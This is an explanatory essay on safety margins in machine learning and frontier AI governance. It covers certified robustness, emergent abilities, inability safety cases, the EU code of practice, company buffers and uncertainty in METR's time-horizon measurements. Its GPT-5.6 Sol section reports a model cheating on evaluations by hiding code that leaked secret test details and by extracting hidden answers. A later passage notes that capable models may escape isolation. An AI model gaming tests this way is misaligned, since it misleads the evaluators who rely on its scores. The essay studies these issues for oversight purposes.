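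A later paper gives safety reserves a mathematical form. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write θ for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as how much the real cases will differ from the training examples. R(h, θ) is the risk of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that developers could have built if they had known θ. The developers then choose h to keep one of these quantities small:

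worst-case ratio = the largest value of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) over all θ

worst-case difference = the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all θ

Suppose a car's camera system misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 6 percent at night, while the best possible systems would miss 0.8 and 2 percent. Its miss rate is 1.25 times the best possible by day and 3 times at night, so the worst-case ratio is 3, and the developers should work on night-time performance.

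This is useful for making a model robust, but it differs from an engineer's safety factor. A structure with a factor of 3 is safer than one with a factor of 1.25, whereas here a larger ratio is worse. The ratio also compares the model with the best possible one, not with the point at which harm becomes unacceptable. If the system misses 33 percent of pedestrians in fog and the best possible one misses 30, the ratio is only 1.1, but the car is still too dangerous to drive in fog. Finally, the ratio covers only the conditions that developers include among the possible values of θ, so a condition they never thought of has no effect on the result.

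*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) defines the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in use. Again, a smaller gap is better, but developers cannot measure it fully until the car is on the road.

A closer equivalent to an engineering margin might be the distance between an input and the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from, say, "cat" to "dog". Varshney and Alemzadeh warn against relying on this distance where training examples are scarce, because the boundary's position there depends largely on assumptions built into the model. An input can be far from the boundary and still get the wrong answer. They recommend having people examine unusual cases.

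### What a guaranteed radius means

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which mainly multiply and add decimal numbers. Their scores therefore usually change continuously with the input, so Parnas's objection applies less directly to them. But the scores can change very steeply, and an attacker can often change the classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

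Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can do this. To measure the size of a change, researchers treat an image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root. For example, changing two values by 0.3 and 0.4 gives a size of 0.5.

One way to get a guarantee is to limit how steeply the score can change. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance, then

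guaranteed radius = size of the score / K

With a score of 0.6 and a K of 2, the radius is 0.3, so every image within that distance gets the same answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

If the developers expect attackers to change images by at most 0.1, this image has a safety factor of 3. The distance meets the conditions for a margin unusually well, because a proof connects it to the failure. However, the failure is a change of answer, which may or may not be harmful.

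Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the limits for the network's layers gives a valid K, but it can be far larger than necessary. Fifty layers with a limit of 1.2 each give a K of about 9,100, and the radius for a score of 0.6 shrinks to less than 0.0001. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances. They test these networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 1, their largest model gives a correct and guaranteed answer for 22.4 percent of the images, up from 14.2 percent for an earlier model. A second model, trained for a radius of 0.14, achieves 41.2 percent.

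Another method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, gives that answer, then

guaranteed radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used for the reliability index. With a σ of 0.5, an answer that wins 90 percent of the votes has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 61 percent has a radius of 0.14. Researchers use a cautious estimate of p, because they can only run a limited number of copies. Even if all of 1,950 copies agree, the guaranteed radius at 99.9 percent confidence is only about 1.35. With 100,000 copies it rises to about 1.9.

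The method takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 runs each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 runs per image and gets correct, guaranteed answers at a radius of 0.14 for 56.08 percent of the images.

They also propose a check that takes less computation, needing only one run beyond the 50 used to choose the answer. It guarantees that, on average, no more than 5 percent of future images will pass the check even though an attacker has changed the answer. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover any particular image or category. If a rare object appears in 1 image in 1,000, the check could miss an attack on every picture of it and the guarantee would still hold.

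### Changes outside the guarantee

These radii are small. A typical image in these tests has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 values. A change of distance 1, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1, as a passing cloud might do to a real scene, moves it a distance of about 39. A person would still recognise the object easily, but none of the guarantees above would cover the change.

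Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested how changes like this affect certified classifiers. They altered small photographs in 15 ways, at five levels of severity, and calculated the average guaranteed radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Fine-grained changes such as random noise reduced the average relatively little, but fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast reduced it by up to about half. Other classifiers trained to handle such changes still did well on the altered pictures, so the pictures were not simply too hard.

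The guarantees were all true, but each covered only images that differ slightly from a clear picture, and the foggy version differs far more. The classifier can calculate a new radius around the foggy picture, but if it has misclassified that picture, the radius only guarantees that small changes will not correct the mistake. Sun and colleagues report that training on more varied images gave an average improvement of 18.3 percent over other methods on one group of altered images.

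Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Position* that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, not whether the answer is correct. Their example is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer with a probability of 0.75. With a σ of 0.5, randomised smoothing would give every image, even a picture of random dots, a radius of 0.34. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" may persuade companies to drop other protections, and note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image.

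Researchers can extend the guarantee to such changes one at a time. *TSS* (2020) measures a rotation by its angle instead of by the change in each pixel, and certifies that the answer stays the same up to a chosen angle. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it raised the share of small photographs with correct, guaranteed answers from 49.37 to 63.6 percent. It also covers blur, brightness and some combinations. Each guarantee still starts with somebody naming the change, as a structural safety factor starts with a named failure mechanism.

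A margin is even harder to define for language models, because the size of a change to a text is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting "not" from "do not delete the backups" reverses the instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Researchers can certify that a classifier's answer will stay the same when a few words are deleted, but a model should respond differently to the backup instruction when "not" is deleted.

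### Does ability grow smoothly with training?

Certified robustness concerns how a finished model responds to an input. Developers also want to know how close a model is to a dangerous ability, and how much closer further training will bring it. Keeping a margin below that ability is useful only if the ability grows predictably enough for developers to stop training in time.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do not grow this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply.

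Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors in different digits are independent, the score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Score for whole answers |
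|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady rise in accuracy per digit looks like a sudden new ability if researchers see only the right-hand column. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, most of the sudden jump disappeared. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests.

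Their explanation makes the jumps less mysterious but not necessarily less dangerous. If a program for breaking into a computer needs ten correct steps, an attacker gets little from a model that manages eight. The harm then follows the figures in the right-hand column, and a developer watching only for working attacks would see almost nothing until late. A developer who also measures accuracy on each step might see the jump coming, if the steps are the right ones to measure and the errors are roughly independent.

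Forecasts of this kind have sometimes worked. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast. Researchers first predicted the probability the model would give to the correct answers, which tends to change smoothly with training, and then converted this into a test score. On a set of science questions, the forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low.

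Trends in ability can also reverse. The GPT-4 report mentions a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when luck produced the opposite result. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse. Extending that trend would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, but it answered almost every question correctly.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on predicting scores for particular tasks and found that scores grew predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different training texts, could change the pattern completely. Broad measures, such as the length of task that a model can complete, have grown more steadily, but a steady average can hide a sudden improvement on a task that worries a developer.

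## Where do AI companies and regulators rely on safety margins?

Many decisions to release an AI model depend on how far its capabilities fall short of dangerous ones. In an inability argument, the developer tests the model, finds it too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and concludes that it is safe to release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument step by step for cyberattacks and describes it as the simplest and best understood argument available to a developer. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would keep a dangerous model from doing harm, or that the model could do harm but reliably behaves well.

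### The inability argument

The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone with technical training but no security expertise might use the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid's software. The developer looks for the easiest harmful scenarios, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

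Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks that resemble the attack, such as exercises in breaking into a deliberately weak system, and finally tests the model on them. The argument succeeds if the results show that the model can't raise a non-expert to the next tier of attacker, which Goemans and colleagues call a cybersecurity apprentice.

This argument can include a safety margin in two places. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on the proxy tasks. It believes a model scoring 60 would give attackers serious help, so it sets its capability threshold, the level at which it must add safeguards, at 40. Its newest model scores 25. One margin is the 15 points between the model's score and the threshold, and the other is the 20 points between the threshold and 60. The model's ability corresponds to the load on the hanging rod, and the ability needed for harm corresponds to the rod's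 strength.

The gap between the score and the threshold has to cover whatever the test missed and whatever changes afterwards. If better prompting would have added 8 points and a later update adds 10, the model's true score is 43, which is past the threshold but still 17 points short of the harm.

The gap between the threshold and the harm allows for mistakes about where harm begins. Suppose attackers can combine the model with another program that does the hardest steps for them, so that harm really begins at 30. A model that scores 39 is then dangerous even though it is below the threshold. More careful testing would not reveal this, because the mistake is in the risk model.

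Neither gap protects against attacks that don't resemble the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of attack separately, because a developer may be unable to foresee or test for them. The template handles these through monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the argument, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. This is more like inspecting an aircraft for cracks than making it stronger. It works best if the developer can withdraw the model, which a developer that has published the model's parameters can't fully do because it can't take back the copies.

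Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that such arguments present a model as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of that work. They also criticise the template for supporting the claim of no risk from novel attacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. That criticism seems right, because monitoring may limit the damage from a new kind of attack but does not show that the model can't enable one.

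### The margin in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Commission calls the code voluntary, but the obligations it covers are law. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, these obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

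For most risks, a company that signs the code must define measurable levels of ability, including at least one its model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in:

- the sources of the risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
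- the assessment, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, for example "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted"

Under-elicitation means the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. This example and the one about later improvements both concern the gap between the test result and the threshold. A mistake about where harm begins would also count as a limitation of the assessment, though the code does not give it as an example. The item on safeguards matters most once a company can no longer claim that its model is unable to cause the harm.

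The code gives no number or formula for the margin, but the company must report the details of its margins, and foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework based on a draft of the code, which describes the margin only as "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". METR (2025) says it does not believe a later version of the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy such wording without deciding how large its margin is, and the AI Office would have to press the company for details.

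An appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires another margin when a company wants to skip outside testing on the grounds that its new model is no more dangerous than an earlier, accepted one. The comparison between the two models must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, using information about incidents, similar models and broad types of harm. The required margin covers only the systemic risks a company has identified, including any found in this search, and the overall risk it calculates from them. As part of analysing an identified risk, the code also requires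 open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing may reveal a new danger, but no margin covers that danger until someone recognises it.

### The companies' own buffers

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a numerical buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute short of a dangerous ability, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that only just avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that ability.

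In 2024 Anthropic replaced this buffer with a qualitative requirement that a model's abilities be far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, called for an adequate buffer without giving its size. Later versions use an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but this was a testing interval, not a safety margin.

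The newer thresholds mostly describe abilities or harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the three companies' wording on cyberattacks and biological weapons, none of which contains a numerical buffer. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The "High" level in OpenAI's 2025 framework includes automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A company can't easily tell how far a model is from meeting either description.

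A safety margin is hard to measure when a company can't tell where its own threshold lies, and Anthropic has had this difficulty. As Anterola and colleagues report, version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy instead calls for a compelling argument that the risk has not increased significantly. In its report on the Claude Opus 4.7 model that month, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It added that the higher threshold, read literally, would already apply to many models, and that it would probably revise the text.

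Companies have sometimes treated a model as if it had crossed a threshold when they were unsure whether it had. Anthropic did this provisionally with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level for biological risk. This works as a sensible margin, since more doubt leads to earlier safeguards. But the company decides how much doubt justifies this after it has seen the test results.

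The companies deal with unlisted risks mainly by revising their lists. OpenAI's 2025 framework has research categories for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for formal thresholds. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Revisions can also remove risks. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk whose threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues, although Anthropic still tests for it.

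Laws do not necessarily fill these gaps. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. If that framework contains no safety margin, a regulator can't use this penalty to enforce one.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues want every company to meet the same minimum thresholds, so that outsiders can check them. For cyberattacks, they use a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Each model can read and write up to 100 million tokens, which are fragments of text. Under their proposal, any model that can complete the whole attack must have stronger safeguards.

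In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed two, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the Mythos result triggered no requirements under it. A company can restrict a model voluntarily, but the proposed threshold would have required both companies to act.

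Anterola and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the model's success rate and require its lower end to be above zero, to keep one lucky result from deciding the outcome. With their method, however, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a 95 percent interval that starts at about 0.25 percent. The rule also does little to prevent evaluators from missing an ability the model has, since a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

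The threshold also has no warning level below it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and about two months later Mythos Preview completed 22. Because only a full attack counts, the score went from zero to six out of ten while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third. A company that wanted a margin could add a trigger based on steps completed, for example at 12 or 16.

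To judge how much protection such a model needs, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack. Their central estimate is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophe. To keep the added harm below that figure, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow.

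The estimate assumes that cybercrime causes 500 billion dollars in losses worldwide each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Attackers' use could be as high as 7.4 percent of the public level if losses are 100 billion, but only 0.74 percent if they are 1 trillion. The size of the required safeguard therefore varies tenfold across this range.

Anterola and colleagues say that most of their other inputs are their own judgements. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, and they compare a yearly total with a legal figure meant for a single incident. They claim with confidence only that unrestricted public access exceeds the billion-dollar mark, which it does across the whole range. They justify the threshold by the change from no complete attacks to some, so it does not depend on the dollar figures. They found too little evidence to propose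 a number for biological weapons.

### Buffers modelled on banking rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules known as Basel III required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets so that they could absorb losses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar rule for models that AI companies use internally. Companies would have to put riskier models under tighter controls and test them more.

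Mehta's main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it did not behave as intended:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous model in the industry for A and the most widely used for R.

In Mehta's example, a company uses Model X as a research assistant. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70, but could be between 0.55 and 0.85 because the company has only partly disclosed which tools it can use. Its reach is about 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. About 400 researchers use it, but it also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The central estimate is

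3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Mehta bases the buffer on the upper ends of the ranges instead:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The cautious figure is about twice the central one. It resembles the characteristic values in building codes, where the extra caution also depends on how uncertain the quantity is.

The company must also test the model enough. Mehta weights each hour of testing by the testers' independence and by their access to the model. The company's own team spent 1,200 hours, which count as 360 because the team's independence score is only 0.3. Outside contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32. A third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

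| Measure | Model X | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted hours of testing | 588 | At least 1,000 for the top tier |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for the top tier |

The company would have to isolate Model X from most of the network, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. An independent evaluation would have to follow before anyone reconsidered its tier.

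Mehta presents the result as an incentive for openness, because partial disclosure puts Model X in the top tier. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because the uncertainty about reach matters more than the uncertainty about autonomy. If the company disclosed everything about the model's tools and its autonomy turned out to be exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just inside the top tier.

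The formula also assumes that reach doesn't depend on capability. A very capable model in a sealed environment scores close to zero, even though a more capable model may be better at escaping. Mehta partly allows for this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models.

This buffer depends less on a list of harms than a capability threshold does. Cutting off network access limits what a model can do whether it is stealing data, sabotaging code or doing something nobody has listed, much as ties in a building help after it loses a column for any reason. The buffer still only limits actions that go through the network, and only while the isolation holds.

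### Commitment without calibration

The best reason to state a margin in advance is that the company then decides how much risk to accept before it has a finished model and a launch date. A company that waits for its test results can make the same mistake as the NASA officials who based a safety factor on O-ring damage they had already seen. An explicit margin also leaves room for some errors and lets outsiders see how much room the company thought it needed.

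The main criticism is that nobody has evidence for how large these margins should be. Goemans and colleagues describe acceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk limits for advanced AI. Mehta calls every threshold in the Model X example illustrative, and acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers may look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Auditors cannot check an AI model's abilities the way they check a bank's capital against its accounts. A central bank can also lend to a failing bank, but no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta responds by treating the measures as first estimates, which trial exercises would test and correct.

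Aviation's safety factor of 1.5 also began with little evidence, so an arbitrary number isn't necessarily useless. But years of flying then tested that factor, whereas AI companies replace their models within months and can't wait for catastrophes to find out whether a margin was too small. Until they have other evidence, they can use a numerical margin to commit themselves to acting early, but not to support a claim about how unlikely the harm is.

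The EU code's reference to the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" suggests a source for such evidence. Companies could record what each model seemed able to do at release and compare it with what testers found later. Mythos Preview completed three of ten simulated attacks in an early government report and six in a later evaluation, though with so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. The same comparison across several dozen models would show how far first results usually fall short, and a company could use that to set the gap between test result and threshold. The comparison would not measure the gap between the threshold and the harm.

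## How much uncertainty in an AI capability measurement can a margin absorb?

To decide how large a gap to leave between a test result and its capability threshold, a company needs to know how far off the result could be. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its data and has studied how much its own choices affect the numbers. The time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

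### From human times to a success curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but don't know the project, so someone who works on similar code every day might finish much faster. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies mainly on experts' estimates.

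METR then runs the model on about 230 tasks, several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a study of its modelling assumptions from March, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

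For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR found an h of about 12 hours. The model's 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6:

| Length of task | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A time horizon is therefore a much less sharp limit than the breaking load of a rod. On this curve, the model completes almost a third of tasks four times as long as its horizon. If attempts were independent, ten tries at one of these 48-hour tasks would give it about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

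Repeated attempts at a task are not independent, however. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails won't help an attacker, but an attacker who can choose among several tasks may find one that the model always completes. If a single success could do serious harm, a threshold based on 50 percent success may come too late.

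### Sampling error

METR's result would have been somewhat different with other tasks of the same kind. To estimate how different, METR draws many samples from its results, first choosing families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to each sample and reports a 95 percent interval. For recent models, the interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results.

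The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR (2026) reports that when it introduced the current version in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. More tasks would shrink the sampling error, but they would not necessarily make the curve fit the results. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60 percent of the time on tasks of 1 to 2 hours and never on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. METR's curve fell below 50 percent at 59 minutes, which understates the model's success on the 1-to-2-hour tasks.

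### What the interval leaves out

METR changes the sample of tasks each time it refits the curve, but it keeps the same type of curve, human times and scoring rule. An error in any of these affects every refit, so the interval does not account for it. This is model-form uncertainty, where the model in doubt is the one METR uses to turn test results into a time horizon.

The March study measures several such errors. Opus 4.6 was then the model closest to the edge of the task suite, so it was the most sensitive to changes in the analysis:

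| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct their lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Surprisingly, a better score on easy tasks can lower the 50 percent horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit poorly. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. METR also tried other types of curve, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

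The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

The task lengths are uncertain because people work at different speeds. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. To correct for this, METR adds more random error to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. It estimates that the correction reduces the best models' horizons by around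 30 percent, but cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent.

These changes all lower the horizon, so a company using METR's headline figure would be on the cautious side. Other corrections raise it. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. Including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

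A margin can absorb errors of this size. If sampling could put the result off by a factor of 2 and the human times by a factor of 2.3, the combined error could be a factor of 4.6 at worst. If the two errors are independent and a company combines them as engineers combine independent variations, the combined error is a factor of about 3.

Equal ratios between time horizons do not always represent equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI models with a more flexible relation between human time and difficulty. This relation was better than METR's type of curve at predicting results that were left out of the fitting. It showed that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement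 than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A fourfold margin could represent much less improvement in one part of the scale than in another, and METR has no tasks long enough to show what happens beyond 30 hours.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often in METR's standard setup than any public model METR had evaluated. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

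| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper bound of the stated interval around 11.3 hours is only 3.5 times that estimate, so both other estimates lie outside the interval. METR says none of these numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

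METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This prevents a model from getting credit for work it did not do, but it also treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have completed honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that assumption but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it did not show. If the concern is cyberattacks, however, finding a way to read hidden code may itself demonstrate the dangerous ability.

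Suppose a company had set a threshold at 40 hours. Under METR's standard scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold with a safety factor of about 3.5, but under either of the other rules it would have exceeded the threshold. To allow for a 24-fold difference between scoring rules, the company would have to act as soon as a model scored 1.7 hours under the standard rule. OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, so the company would have had to act a model generation or more earlier. A margin that wide is of little use for identifying which models are dangerous. Making the tests harder to cheat on would be better, and METR thinks that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

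### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has warned since May that its current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used different evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested the model on five difficult tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

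METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

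A time horizon for software therefore doesn't measure general ability. Horizons vary between fields even on tasks with clear answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, contest mathematics and software, with doubling times from 2 to 6 months. A company worried about biological weapons would need to measure the relevant biological work, and adding a margin to the software horizon would not replace that measurement.

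### Elicitation

Before the main test, METR uses a small set of tasks for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. Later users may still get more out of the model by giving it better tools, training it further on a particular task, or letting it compute for longer on each problem.

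The gain from a different test setup can be large. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. The model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which removes its internal reasoning after each move, and 99.9 percent when it could keep that reasoning. A company with a threshold of 80 percent would have seen a margin of about 17 points in the standard setup, although the model could already score about 20 points above the threshold.

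This is one comparison on one kind of puzzle, in which remembering earlier moves is an obvious advantage, so it does not show how much elicitation usually adds. It also could not have shown a much larger gain, because Astra's score in the standard setup was only 37.3 points below the maximum. The ability behind the score may have no such limit.

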